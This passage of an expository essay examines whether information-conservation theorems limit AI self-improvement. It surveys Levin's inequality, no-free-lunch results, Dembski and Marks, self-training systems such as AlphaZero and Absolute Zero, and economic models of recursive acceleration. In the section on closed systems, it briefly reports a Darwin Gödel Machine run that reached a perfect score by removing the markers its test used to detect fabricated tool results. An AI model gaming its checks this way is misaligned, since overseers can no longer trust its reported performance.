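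Random bits don't get around this limit, although they easily get around the limit on K. A Geiger counter gives a machine random bits but no information about the hidden coin. A guess may be right by luck, but the chance of gaining d bits about the target this way is at most about 2^−d, as *Algorithmic Statistics* and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* both note. For ten hidden coins, the chance of guessing them all is one in 1,024. A machine could build 1,024 successors, each with a different guess, and one of them would be right, but picking that one takes ten bits of information from somebody who has seen the coins.

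### What a successor can still work out

This does limit self-improvement in a closed system. A line of machines that receives nothing from outside can't learn facts about the world unless its starting data bears on them, however intelligent its later members become.

But mutual information counts everything that someone could compute from x, whether or not anyone has done so. Suppose a parent machine has stored a photograph of the coin but has no program for interpreting pictures, so it guesses how the coin landed and is right half the time. It then writes a successor with a picture-reading routine, and the successor is right every time because it can use the one bit about the coin that the photograph already contained.

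The same applies to a machine that has the rules of chess or the axioms of arithmetic. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so Levin's inequality doesn't prevent a successor from finding better moves. For an observer with limited computing time, a deterministic process can create information, as a pseudorandom generator does.

The commenter with the coin accepts that thinking can't replace observation, but denies that people who expect recursive self-improvement have overlooked this. An AI may be able to draw many more inferences from the data it already has. It may also have a great deal of data left to download, and a successor that reads faster or chooses better sources will learn more in the same time.

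"Conservation" is also a misleading name for these results, because information can disappear, as it does on the bad phone line, and machines can copy it. The title of Levin's first paper on the subject, from 1974, adds the more accurate word "Nongrowth" in brackets after "Conservation".

### Mathematical targets

The hidden coin is a fact about the world, but the situation is more complicated when the target is a mathematical fact, such as which programs halt.

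Levin's inequality applies only to algorithms that halt. Vereshchagin describes a process that starts with a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and adds each program's output to a list when that program halts. At some point the list is complete, though the process keeps running the programs that never halt. If n is a million, the process starts with about 30 bits and a short program, but the complete list has a complexity of at least about a million bits. A closed machine can therefore gain a large amount of information about halting that its starting data lacked. It can't know when the list is complete, because another program might still halt, and the list doesn't help it with the coin.

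Levin also proposes a physical principle that goes beyond his theorem, the independence postulate. It limits the information shared by an object that has a short reference, such as a book in a library, and a sequence that has a short mathematical definition but that no program can compute. According to the postulate, the two share fewer bits than the reference and the definition contain together. One of his examples pairs the library of all mathematical publications with the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than 10^10 symbols.

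This is compatible with mathematicians knowing a great deal. A short program can list everything that follows from the standard axioms, so a million theorems can add very little information in Levin's sense. Nobody has proved the postulate, and it applies to people as much as to machines. Even if it is true, it doesn't rule out a machine becoming better at mathematics than the people who built it.

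### Two bowls of oatmeal

Another group of theorems deals with prediction, which is much closer to ability. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner's positive performance in some situations must be offset by an equal amount of negative performance in others. He wrote that a learner that beats chance without specific information about its problem is "like a perpetual motion machine", in a passage that Dembski and Marks (2009) quote in *Conservation of Information in Search*. Yampolskiy makes the same comparison, which Schaffer supports with a theorem. David Wolpert proved similar results in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

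*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example to explain these theorems. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or nasty. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict the other two. Those two can be tasty or nasty in four combinations, and the table shows how many correct answers two different predictions would get for each combination.

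| The two untasted kinds | Prediction: tasty, tasty | Prediction: tasty, nasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, nasty | 1 | 2 |
| nasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| nasty, nasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two predictions also average one correct answer. This average doesn't depend on what the first six kinds tasted like or how the learner made its prediction. A learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one that always expects it to break. So if all four possibilities are equally likely, no successor can predict the untasted kinds better than its parent.

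Of these results, this one comes closest to a conservation law for ability, but it counts only unseen cases, which leaves out much of what a machine can do. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that seen cases are excluded deliberately, to set aside a learner's ability to reproduce its training data. If all eight kinds counted, a learner that remembered the first six would average seven correct answers, while one that guessed every time would average four.

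The theorems also don't account for how long a learner takes, because they define a learner as a rule that assigns conclusions to data. A successor that reaches its parent's conclusions in a second instead of a year therefore counts as the same learner.

### A world that isn't a uniform draw

The main objection is to the equal weights. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but argue that summing performance with equal weights is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where every untasted kind of oatmeal has a 50% chance of being tasty, however many others the learner has tried.

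This proves far more than a defender of the conservation argument wants. If equal weights described our world, a machine couldn't improve its predictions by thinking, and scientists couldn't improve theirs by doing experiments either.

With unequal weights, some predictors are better than others. Suppose the first six kinds were all nasty, and that in worlds like ours this makes it 40% likely that the other two are both nasty, 25% likely that only the first of them is, 25% likely that only the second is, and 10% likely that both are tasty. Predicting "nasty, nasty" then gets 1.3 correct answers on average, and predicting "tasty, tasty" gets 0.7. A program that made the second prediction would improve by switching to the first.

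Wolpert anticipated this reply. He argued that unequal weights could just as well favour one learner as another, and that learners tie again when averaged over all possible weightings. On his view, people who use a learning method have to show that the real weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the problem one level up, where he has to explain why all weightings should count equally. They think the burden of justifying that assumption is his, and that he hasn't met it. Wolpert never claimed that all methods work equally well in practice, since his claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the world.

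Their own version of the theorem does not require equal weights. Any learner that works only from data will do badly in some situation where another such learner does well. This does apply to self-improving machines. If a parent's code determines how it and all its successors will respond to any data they receive, the whole line amounts to one learner and must handle some situations badly, though it may never meet any like them.

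They also report results by Belot (2021) that count against a conservation law. He considers programs that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s, judged by several standards of good performance. For every such program, there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further cases too, so no predictor is best. This refutes the idea that every gain must cause a loss elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the first program could find the better one.

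Yampolskiy also uses the no-free-lunch theorems, separately from his perpetual-motion comparison. He writes that a universal search through possible designs for a mind is computationally impossible because "we have no information to reduce the size of the search space". This is a good objection to blind search, but a machine that revises a working design already has some information, namely code that works and tests it passes.

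### Nine bits

Dembski and Marks propose a way to measure how much such information is worth. William Dembski is a leading defender of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer, and Robert Marks is an engineer at Baylor University. They compare the probability p that a random try hits a target with the probability q that an assisted search does. The difficulty of the problem is −log₂ p bits, and what they call the active information of the search is

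log₂(q/p).

Suppose there are 1,024 boxes and one contains a prize. A random try succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the difficulty is 10 bits. A search that succeeds half the time leaves 1 bit of difficulty, so its active information is 9 bits.

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. The chance of opening it in eight different tries is 8 in 100,000, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. A true hint that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations and lowers the difficulty to 8.6 bits, so the hint is worth 5 bits, one for each wheel. If the digits are all odd instead, someone who follows the hint will never open the lock.

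Dembski and Marks claim that a search can't create the information that helps it succeed. In their view, this information comes from the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search method. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they consider a programmer who has no such knowledge and must first look for a good method. They argue that finding one is at least as hard as the original search.

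In the simplest form of this argument, the chance of success averaged over all possible searches is p. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. For the boxes, p/q is 1/512, so at most one search in 512 succeeds at least half the time. Finding such a search by luck therefore takes at least 9 bits, as many as the search provides.

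In their main theorem, which is much stronger, the difficulty of finding a search grows exponentially with the active information it must provide. If all ways of dividing the probability among 1,024 boxes are equally likely, only one in 2^1,023 gives the right box a probability of at least a half. By this measure, it takes 1,023 bits to find a search that provides 9 bits of active information. But someone who knows where the prize is can identify the box in 10 bits. The 1,023 bits measure how unlikely a blindly chosen search is to be this good, and programmers don't choose searches blindly.

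### Where the nine bits could come from

The 9 bits can come from computing time and a test, without a person who knows the answer. Suppose a closed program has 1,024 possible settings for part of its own code, and exactly one passes a built-in test. If the program tries 512 different settings in an arbitrary order, it has a one-half chance of finding the right one, so by the formula its active information is 9 bits.

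Dembski and Marks agree in their 2009 paper that repeated tries provide information, about log₂ Q bits for Q tries as long as the chance of success stays small. In the lock example, they instead treat all eight tries as one and compare them with eight blind tries. By that standard, the program with 1,024 settings has gained nothing over blind search. But if the program finds the right setting, it still works better than before.

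This is consistent with Levin's inequality, because the test determined the answer from the start. The person who wrote the test needn't have known the answer, as the multiplication check for factoring shows. If the test lies outside the machine, as with the berries, each try is an observation that provides information from the world.

Biologists have made a similar objection. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, point out that most of the "searches" in Dembski and Marks's average run without regard to whether one result is better than another. Some even favour worse results. Any process that favours improvements is therefore already exceptional among them, even if nobody designed it to reach a target.

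They illustrate this with a simple climber that starts at a random DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. It checks the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. After one move, its chance of being at the single best sequence is about 3,001 times that of a random draw, a gain of about 11.6 bits. The chance is still negligible, since there are about 10^602 sequences, but evolution can succeed without finding the best one. In English's simulations, where neighbouring sequences had unrelated fitness, the climber typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

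The two argue that real organisms have an easier task because the laws of physics tend to limit the effects of small genetic changes. Whether a self-improving machine has the same advantage depends on how it works. One wrong character can stop a program from running, while a slight change to one number in a neural network usually makes little difference.

Felsenstein and English accept the theorems, as Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) confirms, so this dispute isn't about the mathematics. An earlier post on the same blog, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), describes what follows from the theorems. The information is already in how fitness varies between neighbouring genotypes, and natural selection transfers it into the genes. In a machine, such a transfer would be an improvement.

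### Versions up to 2026

Dembski has since broadened the claim. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, he compares it with the conservation of energy and calls it "deeply embedded in the fabric of nature". In a 2022 reply to a critic, he wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information".

His fullest version appears in a 2025 monograph, which he summarises in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*. He now compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics, because both state what can't happen. He accepts that stars, planets, minerals and living things have become more ordered over time, and argues that the information behind this order must have had a source.

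Readers criticised the monograph in a forum discussion, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*. One asked how programmers can smuggle into an algorithm something they don't know. Another discussed programs that look for the shortest network connecting a set of points. Dembski and his colleagues had found adjustments in the code that help such a program, but the adjustments are the same for every set of points, even though the answers differ. A more sympathetic reader suggested that Dembski may count as information anything that changes the odds from those of pure chance. By that definition the adjustments are information, but they don't contain the answers.

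The monograph also includes a word game that models evolution by starting from the word A and changing it step by step, with a real word at every stage. A computer search using a fixed word list found no route to TOFU. One of the forum's readers reached it through O, OF, OFF and TOFF. This shows how much the search result depends on which intermediate words the list contains, though it doesn't refute the search.

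Devine had already argued in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design* that Dembski's law amounts to the familiar fact that entropy can't fall in an isolated system, and the Earth is not an isolated system.

Dembski still makes the claim. In 2026, the website Mind Matters republished his essay *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity*, which argues that conservation of information rules out a purely natural account of evolution. An earlier article on the site (Mind Matters, 2025) states the principle more carefully, saying that a system that solves a complex problem must "contain, or have access to," the information needed. A machine that reads, measures and runs experiments has access to a great deal of information. Even the closed program with 1,024 settings meets this condition, because it contains the test.

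## What systems trained on their own output show

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, improved using a test it contained from the start. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no human games, openings or advice on strategy, as they report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

Its neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability p. It also gives a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

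1. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through 800 simulated lines of play. The search produces revised move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p.
2. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends with result z.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This brings v closer to the actual results and p closer to what the search preferred.

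The first games are almost random, but some end in checkmate by luck. The network learns from them, and the improved network then guides a better search.

Training AlphaZero took about nine hours and 44 million games. The researchers used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. After about four hours, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

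AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human player, so AlphaZero was also stronger than everyone who built it. This refutes the maker principle for chess, including the version about deliberate design, because its makers set out to build a strong player and succeeded. But AlphaZero didn't get better at designing learning methods. People wrote its training procedure, which stayed the same throughout.

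### Language models that write their own exercises

Computer programs are as easy to test as chess moves, since running one shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short Python exercises and then solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to work out that 4 gives 9, find an input that gives 9, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the code.

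The model gets one reward for solving exercises and another for writing them. The reward for writing an exercise is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or 0 if the model always or never solves it. An exercise that the model solves a quarter of the time has a reward of 0.75, so the model learns to write exercises that are hard but possible.

The starting model was a seven-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba. Its average score on standard coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 out of 100. On the maths tests alone it rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training exercises were about code. The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training, and the starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

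Such training may therefore only bring out what a model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. That is still a gain in ability when only one attempt is allowed. AlphaZero's network, however, started with random parameters, so it had no hidden skill to bring out.

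Other systems keep the language model fixed and rewrite the program that calls it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes an "improver" that asks GPT-4 several times for a better version of a program and returns the version that a scoring function rates highest. The researchers ran the improver on its own code. On a small set of tasks, the rewritten improver produced significantly better programs than the original. They don't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself didn't change.

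Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a program that rewrites itself, as Schmidhuber proposed, but checks its changes with coding tests instead of proofs. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, again with an unchanged language model.

### Models that mark their own answers

Where no outside checker such as a Python interpreter can mark the answers, a model may still be able to judge its own, because checking can be easier than solving. *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap between generating and checking as the improvement in a model's answers when it discards those it marks as wrong. The gap tends to grow with the amount of computing used to train the model. There was almost no gap on factual questions, presumably because a model that can't produce the right date can't recognise it either. When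 the researchers repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other studies. Asking a model to revise its own text stops helping after a few attempts, and models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is.

*R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) trains a model without an outside checker. One copy of a model sets maths problems, another answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. A four-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on maths tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

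Voting works at first and then becomes risky because it strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model makes 11 independent attempts. The majority is right about 75% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps only on problems that the model usually gets right.

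### Models that copy earlier models

The clearest declines occur when each model only imitates the last. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Later models were worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the decline was minor.

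Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and their models didn't collapse. These models received no new outside data, so keeping the old data was enough to prevent collapse. They also solved exactly a simple case in which each model fits a linear formula to noisy data. In that case, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each model's output replaces the old data, but never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error if the data accumulates.

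In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil (2026) tried to turn the evidence of decline into a general proof. In the first version, from January, he argued that models that learn by matching a distribution must collapse if the share of each generation's training signal that comes from outside falls towards zero. He thought any system that improved itself with less and less outside help would meet this condition. In April, Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) repeated the claim and called self-training "a fool's errand".

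Zenil corrected the claim in a later version. He now considers a model that is a mixture of the true distribution, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 − α. Each generation multiplies the original error by 1 − α. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after t generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1).

The error disappears in the long run even though the outside share, α, falls to zero. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever. So the outcome depends on the total correction over all generations.

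Zenil's remaining claim is narrower and well supported. Suppose a successor R learns only to match its predecessor Q. Its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The second term is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible student is an exact copy. Perfect imitation therefore gives no improvement.

With limited samples, imitation also loses variety, because a rare word missing from the sample disappears for good. Zenil measures variety by the chance that two random draws differ. If each model just reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the last one, this chance falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, half the variety is gone after about 69 generations.

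*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes collapse as a loss of "Shannon entropy / Kolmogorov complexity" in the training data, but the two can move in opposite directions. A coin-flip model that gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 has maximal entropy and a very short description. A successor trained on its samples might use 0.513, which gives slightly lower entropy but takes more bits to specify. A limit on Kolmogorov (algorithmic) complexity therefore doesn't explain why the copies get worse.

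Zenil also ran a small experiment in which learners had to continue sequences produced by hidden rules. After 14 rounds of training on its own output, one learner was right 53.8% of the time. A second learner could ask an outside verifier about randomly chosen cases and reached 99%, while a third chose which cases to ask about and reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement could not be used to tell which had improved.

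The experiment favours the verified learners because the verifier gave them facts about the hidden rule. They are more like the berry-gathering robot than AlphaZero, which had the complete rules of chess before it began. The result shows that self-training can't replace missing observations, but it doesn't rule out improvement by a machine with a built-in test.

### Which of these systems are closed

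Zenil says that self-play, proof checking and timing a program aren't closed loops, because something other than the model's own output decides what counts as success. However, a system can still be closed if its checker was there from the start. The table compares the systems on that basis and treats any fixed language model as part of the system. All of the systems needed computing power and electricity throughout.

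| System | Supplied before the start | Information entering later | Change in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Rules of chess, training procedure | Random numbers | From random play to beating Stockfish |
| Absolute Zero | Trained language model, Python interpreter | Random numbers | Better at coding and maths |
| R-Zero | Trained language model, voting procedure | Random numbers | Better at maths and general reasoning |
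| *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* | GPT-4, scoring function | Random numbers | Better at improving other programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Trained language model, coding tests | Random numbers | Better at fixing bugs |
| Shumailov's chain of models | Trained language model, Wikipedia articles | Random numbers | Worse at predicting real text |
| Zenil's verified learners | Initial data, learning procedure | Random numbers, verifier's answers | Better at continuing sequences |

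If they used pseudorandom numbers, the first six systems could run as closed systems, except for small, unpredictable timing differences between chips. Their K would then stay within the usual limit, yet five of the six improved. Absolute Zero and R-Zero got much of their knowledge from human text loaded before the start. AlphaZero is the strongest example because its programmers gave it so little knowledge.

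The built-in test can also fail. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program was supposed to stop making up tool results, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect this. A second model may not be a reliable judge either. Zenil compared 26 versions of language models and found that some of their errors were more alike within a family than between families, though he calls this finding exploratory.

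### AI systems in AI research

None of these systems builds its entire successor. The closest real example is at AI companies, where language models now write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, though the process is far from a closed loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent figures on how much the models contribute.

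| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About 4 times, from a staff survey published in April 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic, self-reported |
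| Share of research computing used to run coding models | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI, self-reported |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times, from a survey published in May 2026 | METR, from workers' own estimates |

Some of these figures measure activity more than progress. An eightfold increase in merged lines of code doesn't mean a proportional increase in discoveries, and a share of computing can grow 100-fold because it started tiny. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely an overestimate.

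Workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be unreliable. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Tests of AI research skills have mixed results too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

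### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in a result when an input rises by 1%. In their simplest calibrated model, the product of three elasticities has to be greater than 1:

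return to research × research effort's response to AI capability × capability's response to better algorithms > 1.

The first term is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have tripled each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, serves as the measure of capability. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so the third term is 6.5. Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

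The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the gain is about 9% per point. METR's survey figures would give 2% to 4%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have needed to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this estimate is rough, and they think the gain per point is increasing.

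A burst of progress could also stall. Suppose training a model requires two computations that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one came to require almost no computing power, the total would only halve. Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

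Two of the economists wrote in an informal METR note that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that elasticities leave out an important factor, the time each round of improvement takes. He describes a model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, which makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so speed would become infinite by then. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, for example a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but speed can't become infinite in a finite time.

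Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion, because growth may speed up or slow down later. Cunningham and colleagues accept that their condition could hold for a while and then fail. Ord also thinks progress might level off in areas where no automatic test can tell good answers from bad ones, even with unlimited computing.

These disagreements are about the rate of improvement. One common model in this debate is

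dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is ability and k is a positive constant. If r is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is 1/2, it grows roughly as the square of time. Even if r is −1, so that doubling ability halves the speed of further progress, ability keeps growing roughly as the square root of time. If intelligence couldn't increase at all, k would have to be zero.
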